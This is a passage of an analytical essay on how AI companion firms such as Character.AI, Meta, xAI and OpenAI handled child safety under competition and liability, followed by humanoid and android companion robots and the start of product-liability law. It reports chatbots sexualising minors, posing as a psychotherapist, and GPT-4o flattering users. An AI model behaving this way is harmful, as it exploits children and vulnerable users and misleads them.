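Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas (not Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher), left Google in 2021 after it reportedly refused to release a chatbot they had built (Fortune, 2025). Shazeer's public remarks show that he left partly to escape Google's caution. Futurism quotes him complaining at a conference that there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun". Another Futurism article reports that he told TIME a start-up "can move faster".

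Character.AI opened to the public in September 2022 and accepted anyone aged 13 or over. Its slogan is "AI that feels alive", according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. In the Center for Humane Technology's *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, the lawyer Meetali Jain says her clients argue that the company released the app before it had adequate safeguards.

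Her client Megan Garcia is the mother of Sewell Setzer, who died by suicide in 2024 at age 14. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), Garcia told a Senate subcommittee that the app's characters had engaged her son in sexual role-play and that one had posed as a licensed psychotherapist. She said the app had no means of protecting him or alerting an adult when he wrote about suicide. She also said she hadn't been allowed to read his last messages because the company called them trade secrets.

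These are allegations, and a jury may never decide whether such claims are true, because Character.AI and Google agreed in early 2026 to settle several families' lawsuits. Garcia described the launch as a "reckless race for profit and market share", and quoted interviews in which Shazeer said he wanted to launch as fast as possible and let people use the chatbot however they wanted. The interviews support her claim of haste, but they are weaker evidence of a race for profit and market share, since a founder can also hurry because he is excited about his product.

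In an internal message seen by Kalley Huang and Paris Martineau of The Information, the company's interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, told staff in September 2024 that user growth had slowed sharply, partly because of the back-to-school season. Some of the users returning to school may have been university students, but the message suggests that the leadership knew how much the app depended on young people. Huang and Martineau also report that employees were worried about the product's effects on children.

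A month later Garcia sued. On the day she filed, the company introduced changes meant to keep minors out of sexual conversations, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. It must have prepared them beforehand, perhaps because it expected the lawsuit. It later added a separate version for under-18s and a feature that gave parents some information about their children's use. The protections had gaps. After the lawsuit, Futurism found characters on the site that imitated child abusers and were open to minors. Nolan (2025) reports in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* that in October 2025 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein that kept flirting with a reporter who had said she was a child.

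In August 2025 Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, was still defending the app, telling Wired that his six-year-old daughter loved it and that its disclaimers made clear it was entertainment. On 29 October he announced that the company would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with characters from 25 November. Until then it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually reduce that limit.

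Character.AI's announcement that it would ban minors cited news reports and questions from regulators, according to a summary by MLex (2025), a news service that covers regulation. Dupré, in *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors*, notes that the announcement mentioned neither the lawsuits nor any safety research by the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, had ordered Character.AI and six other companies to explain how they protected children. MEXC News' *Character.AI Halts Teen Chats After Tragedies* adds that the day before the announcement, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) thought the timing suggested legal worries.

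The ban probably saved Character.AI money. Anand said that the app had about 20 million monthly users and that fewer than 10% of them gave their age as under 18, according to aggregoctt's *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*, a copy of a news report. At the company's 2025 averages of about 12 cents in revenue and 50 cents in computing costs per user each month, two million minors would have brought in about $240,000 a month and cost about $1 million. Some minors lie about their age, but including them would raise both figures in proportion.

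Character AI lost future customers by banning minors from its chatbots. According to eMarketer's *Character AI cuts off chatbot access for minors amid safety push*, the ban could also make it harder for advertisers to reach a young audience. Enforcement lost the company some goodwill among adults too. Dupré reports that it planned to estimate ages by analysing users' chats and connected accounts. By May 2026 users were protesting about many changes, including age checks and new content filters, according to 404 Media.

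Lawyers for the families disagreed about how much the ban achieved. In Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025), Matthew Bergman said he had never seen a company take responsibility like this in 30 years of litigation. Jain called the ban a good first step but said it didn't change the incentives, because the same designs can manipulate adults. The ban protects children only if the company can identify them, and it leaves the adult product largely unchanged.

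### Meta's written rules

Character.AI could argue that it was a young company with a new product, but Meta had spent many years running social networks used by teenagers and had its own child safety staff.

In August 2025 Reuters published details of Meta's internal chatbot guidelines, which allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comments on a child's attractiveness. Nolan recounts this, as do Knox and colleagues. A leaked company document is stronger evidence than a transcript of one bad conversation, which might be an accident, because someone has to write down a rule and other people have to accept it.

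A Meta spokesperson told Fortune that the examples were inaccurate and that the company had since removed them. Since Meta could only remove examples that had been in the document, the spokesperson may have meant that they didn't reflect the company's real policy. In that case, staff who relied on the document would have been following the wrong standard.

More of Meta's internal messages came out in January 2026, in a lawsuit by New Mexico's attorney general. In them, Ravi Sinha, who led Meta's child safety policy, and Antigone Davis, its global head of safety, agreed that companions needed safeguards to prevent sexually explicit interactions with under-18s. According to other messages, Mark Zuckerberg rejected recommendations for parental controls, including a way to turn the AI features off, shortly before Meta launched its companions. The messages are Meta's own, but its opponent in court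 chose which ones to quote, and the claim about Zuckerberg is other people's account of his decision.

If that account is accurate, Meta knew about the safeguard and could afford it but launched without it, so inexperience can't explain the decision. Companies that make money from advertising have reason to want young people to use a new product, and Zuckerberg believed that people wanted more friends than they had. Both reasons would apply even if Meta had no competitors. Fear of falling behind other AI companies may also have contributed, though the messages reported from the case are about Zuckerberg's decisions, not a rival's products.

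In October 2025 Meta announced controls that would let parents block all AI characters or particular ones, and see which topics their children had discussed. It planned to introduce them early in 2026 in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters until a new version was ready.

Parental controls of this kind cost a company little if most parents never use them, because teenagers keep access unless an adult intervenes. Suspending teenagers' access is much more expensive for a company that wants young users, though Meta presented its suspension as temporary. Sceptics who expected large companies to avoid offering lifelike companions for fear of scandal were wrong about Meta's launch, but partly right about its reaction to the scandal.

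### xAI's Ani

xAI released Ani, the Grok character that steered users towards sexually explicit role-play, in July 2025. Knox and colleagues cite reports that Apple's App Store then rated the Grok app as suitable for children of 12.

In a post that thezvi reprints, a user called Near Cyan reported setting the age to 12 and finding that the character still became sexually explicit. This is one person's account, and Near Cyan didn't publish a systematic test. But anyone could easily repeat the test, and an age setting should work every time.

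xAI had already asked for users' ages, so turning Ani off for anyone who gave an age under 18 would have taken little work and lost only users who admitted to being children. A company that cared about children but feared its rivals would have started with this safeguard. Haste or indifference more likely explains its absence than cost does.

Competition better explains why Ani existed at all. Thubron's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* contrasts Grok, known for its "Spicy" mode and looser restrictions, with ChatGPT, whose maker had avoided sexually explicit material since launch. A company entering a market late has reason to offer what the leaders refuse to. This motive is inferred from the product, which is weaker evidence than Shazeer's interviews or Meta's messages because it doesn't show what anyone at xAI was thinking.

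In a later scandal, users of the social network X prompted Grok to undress people in photographs. Most of the people pictured were women, and some appeared to be minors, according to Shrivastava in *OpenAI reportedly delays release of 'Adult mode' in ChatGPT again*. Thubron reports that some regions banned Grok and that the controversy forced xAI to make changes. Image editing is a different product from a companion, but xAI again added restrictions only under outside pressure.

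### OpenAI's reversals

In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had begun to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. The company later said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings. It also admitted that some of its testers had felt something was slightly off, but it had released the update anyway because its other tests and a trial with users looked good.

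The month-long experiment by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues suggests that any company that judges a model by early reactions, even one without rivals, risks repeating OpenAI's mistake of releasing a model that flatters users. OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly, and since most users probably disliked the flattery, the correction can't have cost much.

GPT-4o was harder to withdraw altogether. After the protests of August 2025, OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT despite renewed protests, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. With 800 million weekly users, that could still be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI gave in when many subscribers were angry but not when few were left, so the number of customers it stood to lose seems to have influenced it at least as much as the depth of their attachment.

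In October 2025, two weeks before Character.AI announced its ban, Altman promised erotica for verified adults, which he presented as treating adults like adults. Later that month, OpenAI estimated that more than a million of its weekly users showed signs of strong emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to MEXC News. OpenAI was therefore planning a more intimate product when, by its own estimate, dependence was already a problem for some of its users.

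The feature, which became known as adult mode, was due in December. That month Altman reportedly declared a "code red" in an internal memo, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, a strong competitor to OpenAI's models. He told teams to focus on the core ChatGPT experience until the first quarter of 2026. In January OpenAI introduced software that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, which it needed before it could offer explicit content to adults. The software mistook some adults for teenagers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT*.

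OpenAI delayed adult mode again in early March 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that other work, including intelligence and personality, was "a higher priority for more users right now", and that OpenAI needed more time to get the experience right. Later that month, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Will Launch a 'Naughty' Version of ChatGPT for Adults Despite Oppositions* (2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the company planned a text-only version. It wanted to rule out erotic images, audio and video because people could use them for deepfakes or child abuse material. Its advisers had warned that erotic chats could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get access to them.

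By the end of March, OpenAI had put adult mode on hold indefinitely. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica.

OpenAI says it wanted to focus on other products, especially tools for businesses, and Thubron notes that it gave the same reason for closing its video app, Sora, a few days earlier. He also reports that investors were worried and that Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president responsible for product policy, had opposed the plan. OpenAI later fired her. The company says the firing concerned a sex discrimination case, and she denies the allegation. OpenAI was already facing lawsuits over ChatGPT's alleged role in users' suicides, and investors had seen from Grok's scandal how a similar feature could harm a company.

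OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since the company closed a product unrelated to erotica for the same reason. If so, the safeguard is fragile, because OpenAI can resume work on adult mode when its engineers have time, and its spokesperson repeated that it still believed in the principle behind the feature. If OpenAI had instead decided that erotic chats were too dangerous for attached users, it would have to explain a change of mind before releasing them.

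OpenAI has meanwhile become stricter with teenagers. On 18 August 2026 it began releasing a version of ChatGPT for them and said it would try to enrol young users automatically (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's stricter teen mode starts rolling out today*). This version has tighter limits on subjects such as self-harm, eating disorders and sexual content (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). It is also not allowed to suggest that it is conscious or has personal feelings for the user, which is close to the rule Suleyman wants for everyone.

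Elgan, a technology commentator, argues that OpenAI has thereby admitted that its ordinary product does harm and that it could turn off the harmful features. The counterargument is that adults may reasonably choose things that children shouldn't have, such as alcohol. This is a good defence of erotica, but it is much weaker for a chatbot that tells adults it has feelings for them, because the user's age doesn't affect whether that statement is true.

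The teen version of ChatGPT may not work as promised either. *OpenAI's "ChatGPT for Teens" Is an "Unsafe" Mess, Testing Finds* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media, the organisation behind the survey of American teenagers, tested it and found that safeguards OpenAI had described were failing. Common Sense Media has campaigned against companions for under-18s, so it may have looked hard for failures, but such tests are meant to find them.

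### Rivalry, carelessness and lost income

The clearest sign of rivalry is in Character.AI's origins. Google reportedly held back a chatbot, and the people who had built it left and released a similar one. Three years later, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that brought them back. In the earlier example of two companies sharing a market, the careful company loses sales, whereas Google lost employees. Its caution delayed the product by a year or so but didn't keep teenagers away from it. Employees at other careful companies could conclude that leaving to launch something riskier pays well.

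Competition also probably influenced xAI's decision to offer a sexual character, and OpenAI's decision to bring back GPT-4o, since unhappy subscribers could have switched to a rival. But it worked against OpenAI's adult mode. The "code red" moved engineers from erotica to improving ChatGPT for ordinary work, and competition for business customers later gave OpenAI a reason to shelve the feature. When companies compete over quality, they may set aside a risky companion feature because it serves too few people.

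Carelessness best explains why companies skipped basic precautions that would have lost them little business to rivals. Luka sold sexual role-play without properly checking ages, and xAI's Ani ignored an age that the user had already given. Inexperience is a fair excuse for Luka, which was small and one of the first companies to face the problem. It is a poor excuse for xAI, which launched Ani more than two years after the Italian order, and an even worse one for Meta, whose own safety staff had asked for protections.

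It is much harder to find a company that gave up income for safety. Character.AI's ban is a weaker example than it first appears, because the company was probably losing money on the users it turned away, and lawsuits and regulators were pressing it to act. Luka's refusal to sell erotic role-play to new customers is a better one, because the feature had been part of what people paid for. Luka restored it for existing users but, according to Kuyda in March 2023, still would not offer it to new ones. However, the Italian regulator could have fined Luka if it had carried on as before. OpenAI may have given up some income by shelving adult mode, but nobody knows how much it would have earned, and the company's stated reason was commercial.

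Most of the changes came soon after outside pressure made the old policy harder to keep. Luka acted after a regulator's order, Character.AI on the day of a lawsuit, Meta after a press report and xAI after bans. This supports the prediction that companies become stricter as expected liability rises, whatever their rivals do. It also suggests that they had misjudged the risk, since several adopted protections they could have added cheaply at launch.

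But these five companies are not a typical sample, because journalists and lawyers investigate companies after something has gone wrong. A company that added a good age check before launch and never harmed anyone would attract no attention. Flourish, the well-being app that never tried to keep users from leaving, may be one of several careful companies that few people have heard of. The hundreds of tiny apps that nobody investigates could also be worse than any of the five.

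## Whether companions will be given humanlike bodies

Replika, Character.AI, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all put their characters on screens. Building bodies for such characters is a different business, and two kinds of manufacturer are moving toward it. Makers of humanoid robots for factories and housework build machines that walk and grip, usually without a humanlike face. Makers of androids and dolls for companionship and sex start with the face and skin, and most of their products can't walk.

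### Robots sold for work

Companies now make humanoid robots by the thousands. Realbotix, an American android maker, tells investors that companies sold roughly 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, and other estimates reach 20,000. According to a market researcher cited in Global Times' *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line*, the Chinese company AgiBot alone shipped about 8,400 in the first half of 2026, or 44% of the world total. That implies about 19,000 robots in six months, roughly as many as in all of 2025. Chinese companies made more than 97% of them.

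At least one of these companies, Unitree, is profitable. It made a profit of 387 million yuan (about $58 million) on revenue of 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, according to Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026), though it also sells four-legged robots.

Few humanoid robots do much work yet. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimated that only a few thousand of the about 20,000 installed in 2025 were working, and that customers had bought most of the rest for entertainment. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) reports his estimate second-hand, but Zhou's company supplies the industry, so he has no obvious reason to understate how many robots are working.

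The accounts of Agility Robotics, an American company with robots in warehouses, support his impression. Da Costa reports in *A Humanoid Robot Company Just Hit Wall Street* that the company took in $1.78 million in 2025 and lost $138 million. About 64% of the revenue came from people or companies with close ties to Agility, and more than half came from five robots that one of its investors reportedly bought. In the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and took in $174,362, according to Nexithon Technologies. Investors still valued it at $2.5 billion when it went public in November.

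Figure, a Californian start-up, has published more about what its robots can do. During a ten-month pilot at BMW's plant in South Carolina, its robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or one part every 50 seconds. In September 2026 the company tested a newer system in 30 homes the robot had never been in, asking it to tidy a living room, fold towels or make a bed. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that the robot completed the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that hadn't first learned from Figure's recordings of human behaviour. These are Figure's own results, and nobody outside the company has reviewed them. If each chore had an independent 56% chance of success, a robot asked to do three a day would finish all three on about one day in six.

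Customers can already order NEO, a home robot from the American-Norwegian company 1X, for $20,000 or $499 a month. 1X planned to start delivering it in the United States in 2026 and elsewhere in 2027. NEO has a soft body, moves slowly and runs for four hours on a charge, according to *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026). Mentat's *NEO* reports more than 10,000 orders in the first five days, but no independent source has confirmed this.

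When 1X's household robot NEO can't do a job alone, its owner can book a session in Expert Mode. A company employee in the United States then puts on a virtual-reality headset and moves the robot's arms and legs remotely. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press demonstration, an operator controlled every movement, yet NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, spent two minutes folding one piece of clothing and nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. 1X has not specified which tasks NEO will do entirely on its own, according to OODA Loop's *1X Neo household robot set to launch by the end of 2026* (2026).

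Using remote operators is honest as long as the company discloses it, as 1X does. When Tesla's Optimus robots poured drinks for guests in October 2024, people were partly controlling them, and Elon Musk didn't mention it on stage. But remote help is expensive. If an operator earned $20 an hour and each robot needed an hour of help a day, wages would be $600 a month, more than the robot's rent. 1X can profit from subscribers only if NEO comes to need much less help, and each session gives the company data to train it.

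### Androids sold for company

UBTech, a Shenzhen company that also makes industrial robots, has made the most ambitious attempt to sell androids as companions. At the launch of its U1 series on 30 June 2026, brand head Michael Tam promised that the robot "will never betray you" and would love its owner unconditionally, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, ‘always loyal’ humanoid robots*. He pointed to 120 million single people in China and 320 million aged over 60. UBTech announced 13,361 orders, about three for every 100,000 people in those two groups.

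Buyers could reserve a robot with a deposit of only 3,000 yuan, or 2.5% of the price of the cheapest model, which was refundable until mid-July, according to The Standard's *Ubtech launches million-dollar bionic humanoid robots, 13,000 units reserved*. Geekweek's *Przełomowy humanoid miał podbić świat* (2026) notes that UBTech has not said how many buyers went on to pay in full.

UBTech had pledged to deliver at least 10,000 androids in 2026. In September its founder, Zhou Jian, acknowledged that it might deliver only 1,500 to 2,000, The Standard's *Humanoid AI companions disappoint buyers with limited capabilities* reports. On 28 September UBTech's online shop told a reporter from National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper, that it was still taking advance orders and had delivered nothing, but UBTech told the same newspaper that morning that deliveries were under way in batches.

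UBTech blames limits on production. The economist Pan Helin thinks weak demand is a better explanation, and the mix of first customers is some evidence for his view. These customers include two Chinese car-dealership groups and a South Korean robot park, which can use an android to greet visitors and draw a crowd. A business that wants an android to attract visitors needs only one or two and has no use for a companion. The dispute will be easier to settle once UBTech can build androids faster than customers buy them.

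| Model | Price | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| UBTech U1 Lite | 119,800 yuan (about $17,600) | Half a body; moves its head, eyes and mouth |
| UBTech U1 Pro | 169,800 yuan (about $25,000) | Full body; cannot walk |
| UBTech U1 Ultra | 880,000 to 990,000 yuan (about $129,000 to $146,000) | Full body with more advanced features |
| Realbotix Echo Tabletop | $11,950 | Torso without arms, for a desk |
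| Realbotix Echo Full Body | $59,950 | Full body; moves its upper half |

At a trade fair in Wuzhen in November, staff said the U1 Pro does no housework and offers "emotional value" instead, according to HK01's *全球首款全尺寸超仿生機械人售價¥17萬* (2026). It can talk for two to four hours on a charge. UBTech says it can recognise more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy, but ETV Bharat's *UBTech Launches U1 Humanoid Series To Bring Companion Robots Into Homes* (2026) notes that nobody has verified this in real use. Some of the company's promotional footage, including a scene of a female model on a beach with her owner, was AI-generated, according to BGR's *Chinese Tech Company Reveals Robot Companions For Sale*.

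The hypothetical android maker in the earlier example had to sell 10,000 robots a year to break even, and UBTech expects to deliver at most a fifth of that. But UBTech has income from other robots, so it can keep trying, as large platforms can keep running companions that lose money.

Realbotix has no such cushion. It grew out of Abyss Creations, the maker of the RealDoll, and still has an intimate products subsidiary, Intima. In the nine months to June 2026, Intima took in $746,000, about a third of its revenue a year earlier, when it was filling old orders. The subsidiary that makes robots took in $184,000, roughly the price of three full-body Echos. Realbotix (2026) plans to build 225 tabletop and 25 full-body Echos for delivery in the second half of 2027, which would bring in about $4.2 million if it sold them all.

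After testing a platform that connects conversational AI to physical products, Intima decided it was better placed to supply hardware for other companies' AI than to build another companion app. Echo already runs on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A companion company that wants bodies for its characters may therefore be able to license its software to a doll maker instead of building them itself.

### What a human likeness adds

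The practical argument for humanoids is that people designed doors, stairs, tools and kitchens for their own bodies, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* explains. This justifies two arms, hands and a certain height, but not skin or a face, and not always legs. The Swiss company Embodied AI (2026) puts its factory humanoid on wheels because factory floors are flat and wheels are more stable.

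The argument for giving companions a face is that people respond to it. Many visitors to the trade fair in Wuzhen stopped to shake the android's hand and take pictures with it. One said that its skin and expressions were like a real person's and that the price seemed acceptable, and another would consider buying one in old age. Others thought that it cost too much and ran out of power too soon. These reactions may not predict demand, because visitors could admire the android without paying for it or living with it.

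In 1970, the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori predicted that people would warm to robots as they became more human, recoil from those that were almost but not quite human, and warm to them again only when the imitation was nearly perfect. He called the dip the uncanny valley. His example was a prosthetic hand that looks real until someone shakes it. He wrote that when such a hand begins to move, "our sensation of eeriness intensifies", according to a post about Echo reproduced by the Greek news site Newsbeast. Mori advised designers to stop before the valley and build robots that are likeable but plainly not human. 1X has followed much the same approach with NEO, which wears a knitted suit in neutral colours.

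Early tests of Mori's idea used artificial blends of human and robot faces, and their results were inconsistent. Maya Mathur and David Reichling published a better test in 2016, using photographs of the faces of 80 real robots. People liked the robots more as they looked more human, then much less as they came close to human, and then more again. The same dip influenced how much money people entrusted to each robot in a game. A company that gives an android a humanlike face to win people's trust could therefore lose that trust if the face falls into the valley.

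The test measured first impressions of photographs, though, while a companion's owner sees the same face every day. Levy expected familiarity to turn acceptance into affection, and it might also make the face seem less eerie. A manufacturer could check this by lending androids to people for a month and asking them on the first and last days how eerie the face seems. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, thinks today's models may be too off-putting to sell well and expects a niche market in elderly care and mental wellness.

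Making a robot's face realistic enough to escape the uncanny valley is expensive. UBTech's head of humanoid research, Jiao Jichao, calls facial expression one of the company's toughest problems because it requires thousands of components and software that keeps the face in time with the speech. The post about Echo compares its face with a standard catalogue of human expressions, which lists about 30 facial muscle actions, eight for head movement and four for the eyes. The tabletop Echo has 17 motorised joints in its head and neck. One motor can move several patches of skin, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that Echo has to leave out many of these movements.

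Robots with humanlike faces and skin also have to compete with cheaper robots without them. The Chinese company PrimeBOT sells personal humanoids from 19,999 yuan, a sixth of the price of UBTech's half-bodied U1 Lite, and built its 10,000th in November 2026. Buyers who want novelty can get far more movement for their money if they do without humanlike skin.

### Hands that can't feel

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, doubts that humanoids will learn to handle objects well. In a 2025 essay, he argued that companies expect robots to learn dexterity from video of people working or from remote operators, but that people rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, and video doesn't record what they sense. Researchers had decades of practice in recording sound and images before neural networks learned to recognise speech and pictures.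 They have no comparable experience recording touch, so Brooks expects companies to spend a lot of money without making robots dexterous.

Companies have since made some progress on both halves of the problem. In July 2026, 1X announced hands with 25 independent movements each that can sense how hard they are gripping and, the company says, build with Lego and close zips (Darth Sahara, 2026, *Робот NEO от 1X получил новые суперчувствительные кисти с 25 степенями свободы*). Figure's jump from 9% to 56% suggests that recordings of human behaviour help. But a clumsy grip that works for towels, toys and bedding could break a wine glass. Robots also still lack software that can use good hands without supervision, as Vargas (2026) points out in *Home robots can already walk*.

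Brooks's argument is a stronger reason to doubt robot servants than robot companions. An android that only talks and holds hands needs no dexterity, which may be why UBTech can already sell one. If dexterous hands take another ten years, companies whose humanoids can't do useful work may sell them for entertainment, as many already do, and for companionship. But a talking android has to compete with an app that gives a similar conversation for $10 a month. If dexterous hands arrive sooner, a family might buy a robot to do the laundry and end up talking to it, much as people have become attached to general AI assistants.

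### Falling, gripping and the Figure lawsuit

A robot that walks can fall on someone. NEO weighs 30 kilograms, so if its centre of mass drops by about 85 centimetres, the fall releases roughly 250 joules, as much as a 25-kilogram sack falling one metre. A robot with the same proportions but twice the height would weigh eight times as much and fall twice as far, releasing sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking robot. An android that can't walk is safer in this respect, though it can still topple.

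A robot strong enough to be useful can also injure people. Robert Gruendel, formerly Figure's head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports his claim that executives dismissed several of his safety proposals because they wanted to get a humanoid to market quickly, and fired him days after he raised concerns. According to Thubron, in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*, Gruendel says he warned the chief executive, Brett Adcock, that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that in the month it closed a large funding round, Figure "gutted" a safety plan he had presented to prospective investors.

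Figure says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and calls his allegations falsehoods that it will discredit in court. He is seeking damages, so both sides have money at stake. His claim that the robots could fracture a skull proves little by itself, since the robot arms in any car factory could do the same. Safety depends on whether the controls reliably keep a robot from using that force near a person. The refrigerator incident, if it happened as he describes, is better evidence of danger because nobody intended the movement. Maintenance records or the refrigerator door might confirm the incident.

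If his account of the safety plan is true, it also counts against the expectation that competition weakens physical safety less than it weakens limits on what a companion says. A broken bone is easy to trace to a machine, but Figure had no robots in customers' homes, so any cost from injuries to the public lay in the future, while investors could provide money immediately. Companies racing for funding could therefore neglect even hazards they would later have to pay for.

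Some evidence suggests that companies do pay attention to physical safety. BMW added safety barriers and partitions for its pilot with Figure. 1X gave NEO a soft, light body and at first blocked it from cooking. Buyers with small children will ask about physical safety, so home-robot companies can use it as a selling point.

Standards would help buyers compare such claims. Embodied AI says it designed its wheeled robot under ISO/TS 15066, an international specification for industrial robots that share space with people, which limits how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. That approach suits an arm bolted to a bench, which can cut its power and stop in an emergency, but a robot that balances on two legs falls over if it loses power. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was still drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that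 have to balance actively. Factories can meanwhile keep people behind barriers, which isn't practical in a home.

### Cameras and strangers in the house

NEO's remote operator sees the house through two wide-angle cameras at about the eye level of an adult. The owner has to schedule the session and let the operator in. 1X says it blurs people, lets owners mark rooms as off limits and changes the colour of the robot's ear lights when an operator is connected. But even with people blurred, an operator could still see letters left on a table, and the robot can't clean rooms that are off limits.

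Customers who need the most help therefore give up the most privacy. 1X's founder, Bernt Børnich, describes a kind of social contract in which early buyers supply data from their homes to improve the robot. Sharing is optional, and the company says the robot also works without it. UBTech's androids have microphones and eye cameras, and the company says it encrypts what they record and won't train its models on it. These promises may not bind a later owner, as Character.AI's users learned when the company put its business up for sale.

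Hackers could misuse the same channels. NEO's owner can steer it from anywhere in the world with a phone app and a headset, so anyone who stole the owner's login might be able to as well. In 2025 security researchers published a flaw in Unitree's robots that let an attacker within Bluetooth range take complete control, and an infected robot could pass the attack to others nearby. A stolen robot account could let a stranger physically act inside the house, in addition to exposing a person's secrets as a stolen companion account does.

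### The case against human-looking robots

One critic wants governments to ban robots that people can't distinguish from humans. He argues that people unconsciously judge whether a stranger seems trustworthy and, if so, lower their guard and cooperate more. This usually works because most people have inherited an instinct to reciprocate. A company's robot would be charming but lack that instinct, and the company would shape it to keep users engaged, please investors and avoid liability. He compares such a robot to a psychopath. He expects it to manipulate people, constantly demand their attention and pressure them to spend, but not to be violent, since that would hurt sales.

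He adds three dangers that apply only to robots that look convincingly human. A person who had grown comfortable with one robot might also trust an identical one controlled by someone else. People might become suspicious of one another if anyone could be a machine. And a robot that looked like a particular person could be used for fraud. He sees few benefits, among them replacing someone who has died, sex work, sports training and theatre. He wants people to be able to tell robots from humans at a glance, without having to ask or look for a mark on the neck.

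Fraud using android doubles of real people is a distant problem. UBTech offers to make an android resemble a loved one, for an extra fee and with that person's consent, but the android can't walk and needs charging every few hours, so it would be of little use to a scammer. A cloned voice on the telephone is cheaper and already works. If the copies improved, UBTech's consent rule would need strengthening, because it protects only the person copied, not a confused parent who mistakes the android for their child. A nearer danger is that a user who trusts an android may keep trusting it after a software update or a new owner changes what controls it.

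There is some evidence that a physical body increases a robot's influence on people. In an experiment published in 2011 by Wilma Bainbridge and colleagues, people were more likely to follow a robot's odd instruction to put books in a rubbish bin when the robot was in the room than when it appeared on a video screen. The robot looked like a machine, which suggests that physical presence adds influence even without a humanlike appearance. The experiment doesn't show what humanlike skin adds or what happens after months of living together. Researchers could give people the same companion on a phone, in a plain robot or in an android for a month, then compare how attached they became and how willing they were to give it back.

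The critic's account of the incentives fits apps better than androids. An app earns money only if people keep using it, whereas an android maker gets most of its money at the sale. Echo's owners also have to subscribe, from $19.99 a month for ten hours of conversation, according to New Atlas' *Americans can now order a US-made tabletop humanoid for under $12,000* (2026). Realbotix's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the products, was 21% across its businesses in the nine months to June 2026. If that held for Echo, the company would keep about $2,500 from each sale, about as much as ten years of the cheapest subscription would bring in.

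The balance would shift if Realbotix cut the price of the body to sell more subscriptions, as printer makers sell cheap printers to sell more ink. Its larger plans cost $39.99 for 40 hours and $199 for 100, or $1 to $2 per hour of conversation, at least 80 times what Character.AI earned per hour. At those prices, an owner who talks for an hour a day instead of 20 minutes pays twice as much each month. Realbotix aims to make the Echo line more affordable as it scales up production in 2027, so the price of the subscription relative to the robot is worth watching.

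A ban on robots that pass for human would affect no product now on sale, because buyers can tell within seconds that a U1 or an Echo is a machine. Enacting it early would therefore burden companies very little. It would also do almost nothing to prevent attachment, since people grow attached to text they know a program wrote. The critic's other proposal, heavy regulation of any robot with a human-looking face, voice and gestures, would cover the androids that companies sell now. But there may be only a few thousand of those in the world, while millions of people talk to companions on their phones.

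## Whether law and liability change what companies build

Governments have hardly begun to regulate androids, but several have made rules for AI companion apps, and courts have started to hear claims against the companies that sell them. These rules and lawsuits can both raise a company's expected liability. In the earlier example of two companies sharing a market, a company was careful regardless of what its rival did only if it expected damages and fines to exceed what it would spend on safeguards and lose in sales.

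### Whether a chatbot can be a defective product

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024 over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Some of her claims relied on product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective design even if it wasn't careless. The companies argued that the app wasn't legally a product and that its characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment.

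On 21 May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, let most of the case go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as missing age checks, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She was "not prepared" to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also let claims against Google continue, including one based on its alleged role as a component supplier.

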